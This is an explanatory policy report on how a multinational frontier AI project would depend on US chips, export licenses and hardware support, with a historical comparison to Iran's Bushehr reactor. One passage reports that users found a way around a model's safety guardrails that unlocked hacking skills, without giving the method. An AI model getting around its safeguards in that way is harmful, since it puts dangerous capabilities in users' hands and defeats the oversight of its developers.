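# Dependence of a joint AI project on one member's chips, export licenses and hardware support

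## What would a joint AI project need from the country that supplies its chips?

Frontier AI models, the most capable ones at any given time, run on accelerators, which are chips built for the arithmetic of AI training and use, such as Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). A frontier developer needs hundreds of thousands of them. American companies design nearly all of these chips, factories in Taiwan make nearly all of them, and the US government decides which foreign buyers may have the best ones. Few other governments could pay for a frontier project alone, so several writers have worked out how a group of governments might do it together.

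A joint AI project is a program in which several governments fund, govern and use shared facilities to develop frontier AI. Its supplier state is the country whose law controls the export of the project's chips or their support, whether or not that country is a member. For a project started in the next few years, the supplier state would almost certainly be the United States. The project could own its data centers and still need ongoing American cooperation to keep them useful.

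### Three proposals

The earliest of the three comes from Oxford. In *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025) argued that "AI bridge powers" could reach the frontier by pooling their resources. These are countries with researchers, data and some computing capacity, but without the scale to keep up frontier development alone. The plan relies on Jupiter, a German supercomputer with 24,000 GPUs, and on five planned EU "gigafactories" with more than 100,000 AI chips each by 2027. Abecassis and colleagues want the countries to share the cost because they project that the leading AI cluster, which cost about $3 billion in 2025, will cost about $20.6 billion by 2028.

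To keep the partnership independent, Abecassis and colleagues want it to avoid computing capacity that is located in non-member states or foreign-owned, because a foreign provider could cut access in a crisis. Yet the chips themselves would still come from abroad, a dependency that deserves more attention than the endnotes give it. In one endnote, they explain that access to enough computing power means, in practice, "U.S.-produced GPUs". In another, they add that the European build-out assumes continued access to hardware sold largely by US companies, and that reducing this dependency would take parallel investment in domestic semiconductors.

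By contrast, *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), by the research organization Forethought, proposes a project with the United States as its largest member. The paper is a self-described work in progress with a draft treaty attached. AGI, artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do essentially all economically useful human tasks more cheaply than people can. The proposed project is modeled on Intelsat, the intergovernmental satellite organization whose definitive agreements took effect in 1973 and which became a private company in 2001, as Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* recounts.

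The founders of this "Intelsat for AGI" would be the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, plus four countries important to chipmaking: the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The United States would hold 52% of the equity, which would carry the same share of the votes. The other founders would share 15%, countries "in good standing" would get 10%, and later investors could buy the remaining 23%. Half of the project's computing capacity would be in the United States and half in other founding countries.

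*The Moonshot* (Leicht, 2026), by the policy writer Anton Leicht, estimates the cost of a joint AI project without the United States. Leicht wrote it in June, just after the US government had used export controls to shut down Fable 5, then the leading AI model, which also cut off allied users. His coalition consists of the EU, Canada and Australia, with an open invitation to the United Kingdom, Japan and South Korea. It would spend about $500 billion over four years, including $275–300 billion on some 3 million Nvidia Blackwell-class chips and the data centers to house them, which would draw 5–6 gigawatts. That is roughly $92,000 to $100,000 per chip, including its share of the data centers.

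Leicht warns that his hardware numbers may be well off and vouches only for the order of magnitude. He also says readers may take the essay as a plan or as a demonstration that nobody will do it. Still, it is the most useful of the three for thinking about supply because it specifies a quantity, which is large but not absurd. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* reports that five American companies expected to spend over $700 billion on capital projects in 2026 alone. No coalition of mid-sized powers could match that, but Leicht aims to match only one major American AI lab, and Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* points out that much of the world's AI computing power is outside the top labs.

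### Inside the project or outside it

Leicht and the Oxford group leave the supplier state outside. It then owes the project nothing, and its reasons to keep selling are mostly commercial. Leicht doubts that these would hold. A government willing to restrict frontier models, he argues, would hardly wave through the chips for a project that aims to build equivalent models elsewhere, and the legal authorities to stop the chips already exist. He sees some protection in Nvidia, which likes having many customers and has influence in Washington, and in American officials who may not take the project seriously enough to bother. Both protections weaken if the project starts to work. On his account the danger of a cut-off is greatest when the members have spent the most and have the most to lose. (He proposes that the coalition threaten to withhold chipmaking inputs in return.)

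Even with the United States as a member, the project would still depend on US export licenses. Forethought's draft treaty lists the ability to buy frontier chips among the benefits of membership, but it contains no terms on export licenses. Half the data centers would be outside the United States, and their chips would have to leave US jurisdiction like any others. The draft requires a two-thirds majority for certain major decisions, namely choosing the lab, releasing a model, and enforcing the project's agreements. Allocating new chips among sites is not one of them, so it would need only a simple majority, which the United States has by itself. The project's board would not vote on export licenses at all, since the US government issues them under US law.

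A supplier state that joins the project has less reason to stop the chips, but about as much ability to do so as before. If the United States stopped them, it would damage a venture in which it holds the largest stake, and its partners would include the Dutch, Japanese, South Korean and German governments, which could withhold supplies of their own. Forethought expects some of these governments to use that threat to get the United States to join in the first place.

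### One accelerator, from design to data center

Those other governments have something to withhold because no country makes an accelerator alone. Nvidia designs its GPUs in the United States with software from two other American firms, Cadence and Synopsys. MacroPolo's *AI Chips Supply Chain Map* attributes 85% of the design stage to US firms and 5% to China. Arm, which MacroPolo lists under both Britain and Japan, licenses processor designs that many chipmakers build on.

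A factory then turns the design into chips using lithography machines, which print circuit patterns onto silicon with light. Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes the most advanced kind, which uses extreme ultraviolet light. The machines go to TSMC, a Taiwanese contract manufacturer, or foundry, that makes about 90% of advanced chips by MacroPolo's count. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes almost all AI computing power as dependent on this foundry.

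The processor needs fast memory beside it. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) consists of stacked memory chips. Its main makers are SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. In November 2026, memory was so scarce that Nvidia had asked TSMC to consider making some, according to press reports relayed by Parekh (2026) in *AI*. Packaging joins the processor and the memory stacks into one unit. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* tracks TSMC's chip-on-wafer-on-substrate (CoWoS), the packaging process that high-end accelerators use, as a critical component. Nearly all advanced AI chips are packaged in Taiwan. Server makers then mount the finished accelerators on boards and in racks, which go to the data center.

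The American, Dutch, Taiwanese and South Korean governments each control a step that the project cannot skip, but their restrictions would take effect at very different speeds. If the Netherlands refused to export lithography machines, TSMC would keep making chips with the machines it already has, and the shortage would come later, when planned factories failed to open. A halt in Taiwan would stop the supply of new accelerators as soon as those already in the pipeline ran out. South Korea could reduce the memory supply almost as quickly, though Micron would remain as a supplier.

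A company's location is also limited evidence of a government's control. In *AI supply chain country report*, Liu and Turobov (2026) divide the AI supply chain into 14 layers and 137 elements, and they distinguish where companies are headquartered from where production happens. Switzerland holds nine positions by headquarters but only one by territory, while Vietnam holds one by headquarters and four by territory. They caution that neither measure is enough to establish that a government has control. To have control, a government needs a law that covers the item and a company that will obey that law.

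The United States has the broadest legal reach of the four. Its law covers chip design and, through a rule on foreign goods made with US technology, much of the production in foreign factories. It can also apply to finished chips after they are sold. Taiwan has the factories but is much more vulnerable. Forethought's proposed Intelsat for AGI would leave Taiwan, where its chips would be made, out of the founding group to make Chinese participation more likely.

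### Who sells the chips and who has them

Analysts compare accelerators by converting them into H100-equivalents, named after the Nvidia chip that was the most widely used in 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* explains the conversion, which divides each chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by the H100's. One million of Google's TPUv7 chips, each about 2.3 times as fast as an H100 on paper, count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. Voronoi's *Ranked* gives shipments in this unit for the last quarter of 2025, and the percentages below Nvidia's are calculated from those counts.

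| Seller | Home country | H100-equivalents shipped, Q4 2025 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | United States | 2,960,000 | 65.5% |
| Google | United States | 976,000 | 21.6% |
| AMD | United States | 226,000 | 5.0% |
| Amazon | United States | 221,000 | 4.9% |
| Huawei | China | 132,000 | 2.9% |

American companies therefore sold about 97% of the total for these five designers. Such estimates are rough. Epoch AI, a research group, gives ranges that mostly span a factor of two in its own sales figures for the same five, and the count leaves out smaller makers. But doubling Huawei's number would still leave the American share at about 94%.

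The ranking among the American firms is less settled. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped about 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026. Their combined computing power was 2 million H100-equivalents, double the previous quarter's. At that rate, Broadcom would take a little under a year to ship as many chips as Leicht's project wants over four years. But if the project switched from Nvidia to Google, it would still be subject to the same export law.

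The map of where chips end up is nearly as lopsided. In Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, an estimate from October 2026 has 72% of the AI computing power added since 2022 going to the United States and about 10% to China, including the chips China makes itself. That leaves less than a fifth for everyone else. The American share is rising: 何映辰 (2026), in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*, reported from the same research that it reached 78% in the first half of 2026. (Abecassis and colleagues give 75% for the United States, 15% for China and 5% for the EU in late 2025, but they drew on a different dataset, of AI supercomputers, so the two sets of figures do not show a trend.)

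Five American companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, together owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*. A joint project would be queuing behind them for chips. *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, found that chip production was limiting new computing capacity and that additional factories take years to build. It concluded that the shortage gives the United States more leverage and more reason to care where each chip goes. The shortage could also leave a joint project without enough chips even if no one intended to punish it.

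### What the supplier state provides

Most obviously, the project would need new chips for the first build, for expansion, and later to replace a generation that has fallen behind. Leicht's purchase runs over four years, so the project would have to stay on good terms with the supplier country for that long.

Along with the chips, the project would need export licenses. An export license is a government's permission to send a controlled item, software or technology to a foreign destination or person. It can also cover a technical document, or a foreign engineer's access to one. A project with sites in several countries may also need the supplier state's permission for a re-export, such as moving a rack of accelerators from Germany to Canada, even if both countries are members and the project has paid for the rack.

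The chips also need software. They cannot run without firmware, which is low-level software stored on or loaded into the chip. Researchers use the hardware through a further layer of drivers and programming libraries. The manufacturer writes most of this software and fixes its bugs and security holes, and customers come to expect regular updates.

The last item is spares and repair, which covers replacement accelerators, memory, network parts and power supplies, and the manufacturer's help in diagnosing faults. It is easy to forget. Leicht does not list spares, repair or software support in his budget, though he may include them in the price of the chips. The items he does list, from salaries to compensation for local residents, add up to between $486 billion and $511 billion, which accounts for his whole budget.

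### Four kinds of interruption

A supplier state can interrupt this flow at several points, and "cut off" is too vague to describe the different effects.

If the supplying country refuses to provide more chips, the project's installed machines keep running as before. But Epoch AI finds that the computing power of newly sold AI chips doubles every nine months, so the project quickly falls further and further behind others even if none of its hardware breaks.

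A government revokes a license when it takes back a permission it has already given. This can affect chips the project has paid for that are still in a warehouse. Depending on the terms, it can also cover software, technical help or transfers between sites. Unlike a refusal, a revocation comes after the project has made plans, and probably payments, based on the license.

A manufacturer that withdraws support stops providing firmware, software updates, spare parts or repairs, either because its government orders it to or because it wants to avoid legal risk. The data center keeps working at first, and how long it lasts depends on how often parts fail and how much the operators can fix themselves.

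Disabling installed chips is the most drastic of the four. Someone other than the operator shuts down working hardware through a mechanism usually called a kill switch. The loss is immediate, and spare chips may not help if they contain the same mechanism.

One government order could exercise several of these powers at once, or a supplier state could refuse new chips for years while its companies kept servicing the old ones. Forethought's design would share only one of the four powers, by giving the leadership of every founding member access to kill switches in the project's data centers, including those in the United States. The US government would keep most of the power to refuse chips, revoke licenses and withdraw support, apart from anything the Netherlands or South Korea could withhold further up the supply chain.

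## How can a supplier state cut off its partners, and how fast?

The United States can stop a shipment of accelerators on the day it decides to, without accusing the buyer of anything. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, administers the Export Administration Regulations, which cover civilian goods that also have military uses. Most of its power comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The regulations give an exporter almost no procedural protection when BIS takes away a license, though they provide a fair amount when the exporter applies for one.

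### Who needs a license today

Whether an exporter needs a license depends on the item, destination, user and use. Advanced AI chips require one for destinations in Country Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, which are lists of countries that Washington considers risky, and for five more countries since November 2026, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Group D:5 consists of countries under a US arms embargo, including China. The location of the buyer's headquarters also matters. BIS guidance of May 31, 2026 confirmed that a Chinese company's subsidiary needs a license for these chips wherever it operates, according to *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D5 and Macau* (2026).

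Germany, Canada, Australia and Japan are in none of these groups. Most sites of a joint AI project could therefore receive accelerators today without a license, and the United States would have no license to revoke. But the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes the lists and can change them. In January 2025 it published the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, which extended the license requirement for advanced chips to the whole world. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes the rule's three tiers. Eighteen close allies received preferential access, countries under an arms embargo got almost nothing, and everyone else was in a middle tier with caps on imported computing power. Some of the loudest complaints came from allies in that middle tier.

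The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, but BIS did not formally remove it until November 2026. A government planning a four-year chip purchase in early 2025 would have seen the legal position change twice by the end of 2026.

When an exporter does need a license, the procedure is slow but orderly. *Application Processing, Issuance, and Denial* (part 750 of the regulations) gives the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) 90 days to decide an application or refer it to the President. The Departments of State, Defense and Energy may review the application, and if they disagree, the case can be escalated through three committees. The 90-day limit is not firm, because the clock stops while BIS checks the recipient or seeks assurances from a foreign government. If BIS intends to refuse, it must give its legal grounds in writing, and the applicant has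 20 days to respond and can appeal later.

A license normally lasts four years and sets a quantity and a dollar value. BIS can grant a longer term for a multi-year project. Leicht's four-year purchase would just about fit within the standard term, but the spare parts for it would not.

### Taking a license back

These protections end once BIS has issued the license. Section 750.8 makes every license "subject to revision, suspension, or revocation, in whole or in part, without notice". BIS can stop a shipment at any stage. If the goods are already at sea, it can order the carrier to bring them back or unload them at any port of call.

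The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can revoke an export license even if the holder has done nothing wrong. A 2011 amendment made clear that BIS can do so because a US interest has arisen since it issued the license, and that "a foreign policy interest" is enough (BIS, 2011). That wording seems to cover almost any dispute between allies. eCFR's *Protective administrative measures* lists license exceptions, which let exporters ship certain goods without applying for a license, as revocable too. BIS has used such powers against companies from allied countries, as when it withdrew the standing authorizations of South Korean-owned chip plants in China in 2025.

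Section 750.8 does not let BIS recall chips that have already arrived, so they stay in the data center and keep running. But BIS can require a license to re-export them or to transfer them to a different owner in the same country (an "in-country transfer").

### Imposing a new requirement

Most allied sites need no license now, so a cut-off would probably begin with a new license requirement. BIS can impose one on a single supplier by letter, on everyone by rule, or on a single customer by adding that customer to a list.

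A supplier state can cut off a partner most quickly with an is-informed letter. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* describes this as a confidential written notice telling one company that it now needs a license to export something. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) notes that the US Commerce Department has used such letters fairly regularly for chips and chipmaking equipment bound for China. The letters often come before a public restriction. The government does not publish them or address them to the foreign customer, which may learn of one only when its supplier stops delivering.

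An interim final rule covers every exporter. It takes effect first and the public comments afterward, which reverses the usual order of US rulemaking.

The Entity List names foreign organizations that suppliers may not serve without a license, and BIS could add the joint project itself or one of its labs. In October 2023 it added two Chinese chip developers and their subsidiaries, a total of 13 entities. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* explains that foreign factories then needed a US license before sending these companies chips. In 2025 BIS extended such restrictions to affiliates of listed companies, which would matter to a project with many shareholders. It then suspended the extension for a year, to November 9, 2026, and may prolong the suspension (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025). S&P Global (2026) reported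 in July that BIS had added no one to the list since October 2025, the longest gap since 2008.

US export controls can cover the chips even though TSMC makes most of them in Taiwan, because the foreign direct product rule extends the regulations to goods made abroad with US technology. For advanced chips, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *AI Diffusion Rule* covers foreign-made items "destined to any location worldwide". BIS kept this clause when it removed most of the Diffusion Rule, which Morrison Foerster call a major development. An accelerator designed in Europe and made in Taiwan can therefore fall under US law even if it never enters the United States. European governments fought a similar claim to jurisdiction abroad in 1982, when the US government tried to stop their companies from supplying a Soviet gas pipeline.

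### Repairs, updates and advice

Supporting a chip can count as an export even when the chip itself does not move. According to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), BIS has long treated shipping hardware abroad, transferring software code, and offering software for download outside the United States as exports. A replacement board sent to Germany and a firmware update downloaded by a technician there are therefore both exports.

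Remote advice can count as an export, depending on what the supplier shares. Historically, BIS did not treat a foreigner's use of software on an American server as an export, provided that the user received no code, license key or controlled technology. An Nvidia engineer who talks a customer through a public manual probably exports nothing, but sending the customer unpublished repair instructions may be an export of technology. The Federal Register's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions* (2024) separately clarified the rules for software keys, which unlock hardware or programs the customer already has.

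Spares and updates can currently go to close allies without a license in general, and there is also a license exception for replacement parts. In its October 2023 chip rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security clarified the limits on that exception for companies headquartered in embargoed countries, wherever the companies are located. The bureau could write similar limits for other customers.

The harshest way to cut off servicing is a denial order, which the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can issue temporarily. Its standard terms forbid others to service US-controlled items that the named party holds, which includes installing, maintaining, repairing, modifying and testing them.

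| Measure | Chips on order | Chips in transit | Chips installed |
|---|---|---|---|
| New rule | Wait for a license | Sometimes a short grace period | Keep running; moving them, and sometimes using them differently, needs a license |
| Revoked license | Stop | BIS can order them unloaded or returned | Keep running; parts and updates under that license stop |
| Is-informed letter | The named supplier needs a license | Depends on the letter | Keep running; that supplier's parts and updates stop if the letter covers them |
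| Entity listing | Every supplier needs a license | Depends on the notice | Keep running; controlled parts and updates need a license |
| Denial order | Stop | Stop | Keep running, but nobody may service them |

As written, the law lets a supplier state cut off supplies to a data center but not shut it down. Two events in 2026 showed how quickly BIS can act.

### The letter of June 12, 2026

Anthropic released its Fable 5 model to the public on June 9, according to the AI Safety Newsletter's *AISN #75*. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that three days later, on a Friday at 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time, the company received a letter from the Commerce Department signed by Secretary Howard Lutnick. The letter required Anthropic to get a license before making Fable or its sister model Mythos available to any foreign person anywhere, including the company's own foreign employees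 in the United States. Anthropic could not separate foreigners from Americans at short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone.

A reported way around the models' safety guardrails, which gave users access to unrestricted hacking skills, prompted the letter. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in it. One is a section of the regulations that lets BIS require a license if goods might reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. The other is the 2018 Act's clause on interim controls for emerging technologies essential to national security. Mayer Brown finds no precedent for using them against every foreigner in every country.

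Both grounds also assume that using a model over the internet is an export. The Harvard Law Review calls this a considerable stretch, because a user who types a question never receives the model's code or weights (the numbers that make it work). Rozenshtein judged the authority plausible. A customer with employees in Canada sued on June 23 to have the order set aside.

Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told a House committee in July that the letter had not gone through interagency review and that the law did not require it, S&P Global reported. He said the decision was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks. State, Defense and Energy review license applications, but BIS can issue a letter that creates the need for a license without their review.

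American institutions regained access first. On June 26, a second letter let Anthropic restore Mythos to a list of approved organizations, and Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*. International users regained Fable on July 1, with tighter guardrails, after about two and a half weeks of negotiations.

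Until then, businesses and governments in allied countries had no access to the models. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that these customers had received no warning and had no remedy under their contracts. Some firms had built the models into their daily operations and had to stop in the middle of tasks. French President Emmanuel Macron warned that European governments could not build on models that somebody might switch off overnight.

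The procedure would work just as well for chips. The government could send Nvidia the same kind of letter on a Friday evening, with no published criteria and no exemption for allies. That letter would be easier to defend legally than the June letter to Anthropic, because a chip is clearly an item and shipping one abroad is clearly an export. The best arguments against the June letter would therefore not be available to the joint project's lawyers. It is less clear whether the government could justify cutting off a close ally under a rule about military intelligence in China and Russia, but it could cite the risk that chips would be resold.

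The immediate damage would be much smaller, though. Fable ran on computers that Anthropic could control, whereas a joint project would have the accelerators in its own buildings. A letter to Nvidia would stop deliveries, parts and updates, but the project's models would keep running. Nvidia also knows where it ships its products, so it could obey a narrow order without cutting off everyone else.

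One part of the June letter would inconvenience a multinational workforce, because US law treats the release of controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export to that person's home country. If half the data centers are in the United States, as in Forethought's design, German or Japanese engineers working there could need a license to read documents about that technology.

### The chip rule of November 2026

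The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) put its interim final rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026; RIN 0694-AK50) on public display on November 16. The rule took effect on November 19, and the public has 60 days from that date to comment while it is in force. Johnson notes in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) that Commerce relied on the 2018 Act to skip the usual notice.

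The rule requires a license for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. BIS's reason is that these countries "present a higher-than-normal risk of diversion", meaning that chips sold there may end up with someone else. The Commerce Secretary can add any other country after consulting either the Secretary of State or the President's national security adviser. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if the exporter meets reporting requirements. An American cloud company in Malaysia can therefore keep receiving chips without the license that a Malaysian competitor would need.

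These five countries get little transition time. Morrison Foerster describes a 30-day grace period, with conditions, for shipments already on their way. It did not cover chips that a buyer had paid for but that were still in a warehouse on November 19.

The rule's section on remote access sets a longer period of 90 days. Chinese companies that could not import advanced chips had been renting them in other countries' data centers, which US law did not forbid. Exporters now need a license if they know that a data center anywhere will provide a "significant" amount of computing power to companies based in China or another embargoed country. Data centers already providing this much must obtain a license by mid-February 2027 or "face future export restrictions". BIS may take 90 days to decide an application, so an operator would have had to apply on the first day to be sure of a decision by the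 deadline. Commercial recommender systems, such as those that online shops use to suggest products, are exempt.

The threshold for "significant" is 12 million units of total processing performance, which multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it works with. An H100 is rated at about 15,800, so about 760 of them reach the threshold, equal to 3% of the GPUs in Jupiter, the German supercomputer in the Oxford group's plan. BIS counts linked data centers together, so the project could not stay below the threshold by splitting a Chinese customer's computing among several connected sites.

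This part of the rule also applies to chips that are already installed. If a data center starts serving such customers after receiving its chips, the owner or operator must get a license, even one that had no part in the original purchase. The chips keep working, but US law now governs whom their foreign owner may rent them to. Morrison Foerster adds that BIS made "contestable" assertions about the legal status of earlier deployments, so some operators may find that they were in violation before the rule existed.

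The rule also makes it harder for chip designers in countries with a license requirement to have advanced chips made at foreign factories, which would hamper a member that wanted to design its own. Governments that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions, new license requirements and a lower status in the US export-control system. Singapore was reviewing the rule in November, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Sets AI Export Controls for Singapore and Global Data Centers* (2026).

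### Why a supplier state wants these powers

The American case starts with the diversion of chips to Chinese companies. Asia Times reports that when Washington dropped the Diffusion Rule, many Chinese companies rushed to build data centers in Singapore and Malaysia and fill them with Nvidia chips. Industry estimates suggest that hundreds of thousands of banned chips may have reached Chinese-owned subsidiaries this way. Johnson cites reports that Nvidia made $12 billion in deals with a Chinese company called Megaspeed, and that some of the chips may have ended up in China. These figures are rough, but even a fraction of the chips would be enough for a large training cluster. Better location verification, a technical check that a chip is where its license says it should be, might let the government rely less on sales bans.

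In its November rule, BIS also warns that models Chinese companies train on American hardware could have uses including better weapons, coordinated cyber-espionage, theft of algorithms and disinformation. The rule aims to bring remote access into line with existing controls on physical shipments, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). ("Super intelligence" is the term the US government now uses for AI.) John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, welcomed the rule, saying it closed loopholes that China had exploited for years (Select Committee on the CCP, *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting*, 2026).

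If BIS announced a restriction three months ahead, buyers would use the time to stock up, and nobody could get those chips back. This is a good argument for stopping new shipments without notice, but a weaker one for cutting off repairs and updates that way, because the supplier state can still do so for as long as the machines need support and loses little by waiting a few months.

### What allies object to

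Allies rarely dispute that the United States may keep its chips from the Chinese military, but they object to being treated under the same procedures. The June letter had no published criteria and at first no exceptions for allies. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, similarly complained that the government increasingly makes major policy through private letters to individual companies instead of transparent rules that apply to all. At the same hearing, Keith Self, a Republican member, asked whether Congress should look harder at the agency's policies instead of paying for more enforcement. Kessler replied that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security".

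The US administration seems to know that its power to cut off partners is a problem. *AI #179 Part 2*, an issue of Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, mentions a report that Secretary of State Marco Rubio told US diplomats to play down talk of an American technology "kill switch". They may find that difficult while the regulations let the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) withdraw any license without notice.

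The supplier's reasons justify many controls, including licenses for high-risk destinations and the power to stop a suspicious shipment at sea, but they don't explain why a project with known sites, inspected by several friendly governments, should be as exposed to a change in foreign policy as an unknown trading company in Malaysia. The United States could give up some of its discretion over such a project and still pursue smugglers.

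### Companies and other governments can stop too

A manufacturer can stop supplying chips without a government order. In November 2026 Nvidia chose to stop its sales to China, although in January the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) had made some of them eligible for case-by-case approval. An export license permits a company to sell but does not require it to. A promise from Washington would therefore cover only part of a joint project's risk, and the project would also need a contract with the manufacturer.

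China is another possible supplier state besides the United States. Woodward and Rogoyski note that it has its own export controls and could restrict future models from its companies. It has already restricted exports of materials. In April 2025 it began to require export licenses for seven rare-earth elements, effective on the day of the announcement.

The Dutch government licenses exports of ASML's advanced lithography machines. At the start of 2024, ASML disclosed that the government had partly revoked a license for shipments to China. South Korea licenses exports of strategic goods and can also block exports of designated "national core technology", which includes the know-how for making advanced memory.

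Japan has used such powers against its neighbor South Korea, a fellow US ally. On July 1, 2019, during a dispute over wartime forced labor, Japan announced stricter licensing for exports of three chipmaking chemicals to South Korea. The restrictions took effect three days later and lasted until March 2023. Both countries are among the founding members in Forethought's plan for an international AGI project.

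## What happened when Siemens left Iran's Bushehr reactor unfinished?

The Bushehr nuclear power plant, on Iran's Persian Gulf coast, has a five-decade history, long enough to show how losing a supplier affects a large project. The American cut-offs of 2026 are too recent for that. A company part-owned by Siemens, the German industrial group, started building the plant in 1975 and left in 1979. The first unit began supplying the grid in September 2011, thirty years after the German company was due to finish it, with a Russian reactor inside the German building. Losing the supplier explains only part of that delay, because Iran itself did not want the plant for several years and Iraq then bombed it.

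### The German contract

Iran's ruler, Shah Mohammad Reza Pahlavi, made nuclear power a priority in 1974, when an oil boom had filled his treasury. In a letter that July, Kraftwerk Union (KWU), which the German manufacturers Siemens and AEG had founded in 1969, offered to build complete plants, train Iranian technicians and discuss producing fuel (Hoerster and Biagoschi, *Turn-key Nuclear Power Plants for Iran including Fuel Management*, 1974). KWU had finished or was building 27 plants on turnkey terms, under which the contractor hands over a working plant and the customer needs little expertise of its own.

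The West German government was keen too. KWU's head, Klaus Barthelt, wrote to thank a senior economics ministry official for his support, saying the order would protect jobs and, unusually, needed no federal money. Officials also agreed to cooperate with Iran in the future on enriching uranium and reprocessing spent fuel, according to the Wilson Center's *West Germany's Secret Nuclear Assistance to Iran*. The agreement, which they kept from the public, became obsolete when the Shah fell.

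*Iran's Nuclear Odyssey* (Vaez and Sadjadpour, 2013) gives the fullest account of what followed. KWU was to build two reactors of 1,196 megawatts each for $4.3 billion. It broke ground in August 1975 and planned to finish in 1981. When work stopped in 1979, the second reactor was about half built. The first was about 80% complete according to *Design issues concerning Iran's Bushehr nuclear power plant VVER-1000 conversion*, and almost 90% complete according to the Russian builder's history.

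### Who ended it

Sources disagree about who stopped the project. *Bushehr Nuclear Power Plant (BNPP)*, a profile by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, says Iran halted it because of the revolution. *Bushehr*, from the Federation of American Scientists, similarly says the new government abandoned it. But a KWU spokesman said in 1991 that the company had unilaterally canceled the contract after a default, according to *Kraftwerke Union Seeks Permission to Finish Bushehr Nuclear Plant* (1991), a report in the Middle East Economic Survey.

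These accounts are consistent when the events are put in order. The Shah's last prime minister, Shahpour Bakhtiar, had already begun to cut the nuclear program when work at Bushehr stopped in January 1979. Iran fell behind on its payments, by $450 million according to KWU. The revolutionaries who took power in February saw the plant as a costly Western imposition, and their leader, Ayatollah Khomeini, proposed storing wheat in it. In July KWU ended the contract, by which time it was fairly sure that Iran would cancel anyway. Because Iran defaulted first, most of the responsibility for the 1979 halt seems to lie with Iran.

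After Iranian militants seized the US embassy in Tehran that November, Western countries refused to deliver machinery that Iran had already bought, Vaez and Sadjadpour write. This was a supply cut-off in the usual sense, but by then neither side was still building the reactor.

Iran went to arbitration, and in 1982 the International Chamber of Commerce ruled that the German companies had to deliver some 80,000 pieces of equipment. Iran got no compensation for the unfinished reactors or for the fuel it had paid for. It claimed $5.4 billion and turned down a German offer to settle by building modern gas-fired power plants instead. In August 1992 an Iranian official announced that the country was suing Siemens (MEES, *Iran Sues Siemens over Unfinished Bushehr Nuclear Plant*, 1992). The dispute was still open in 1998, and in 2013 Vaez and Sadjadpour wrote that the claims had failed.

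An arbitrator could order Siemens to hand over parts, but nobody could make the company come back and assemble the reactor. Iran had a turnkey contract, so that work was most of what it had been buying.

### Sixteen years without a builder

Iran changed its mind about the plant in 1984, when wartime blackouts increased its need for electricity. Iraq, at war with Iran since 1980, bombed the site that March and six more times by July 1988. Engineers from Siemens and a German technical inspection body later estimated that repairing both units would cost between $2.9 billion and $4.6 billion, compared with the roughly $2.8 billion Iran had spent on the whole German project.

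KWU looked at the job in 1984 and declined to resume it during the war. Other offers did not lead to a deal. In March 1987 the president of an Argentine nuclear firm, which KWU partly owned, announced that six foreign companies had proposed to finish the first unit. KWU's spokesman denied any knowledge of such a proposal, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1987). The Soviet Union agreed in principle to complete the plant in March 1990.

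A year later KWU formally asked the German government for permission to finish the plant, and a spokesman for Iran's atomic energy organization said KWU would complete the work in the "near future" (MEES's *Kraftwerke Union to Finish Bushehr Nuclear Plant* (1991)). In May a headline in the trade weekly *Nucleonics Week*, which Vaez and Sadjadpour cite, predicted that the government would refuse, and KWU never went back.

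NTI's profile says Siemens refused to continue under extreme diplomatic pressure from the United States. The pressure is well attested, but Siemens had formally applied to do the work, so it is more likely that its government refused the application or let it lapse. *Design issues* gives the probable reasons: Western worries that Iran would build nuclear weapons, and the bombing. The default of 1979 was long past by then. This episode is the most relevant part of the Bushehr story for a joint AI project, because the supplier state blocked a plant that the customer wanted and the manufacturer was willing to build.

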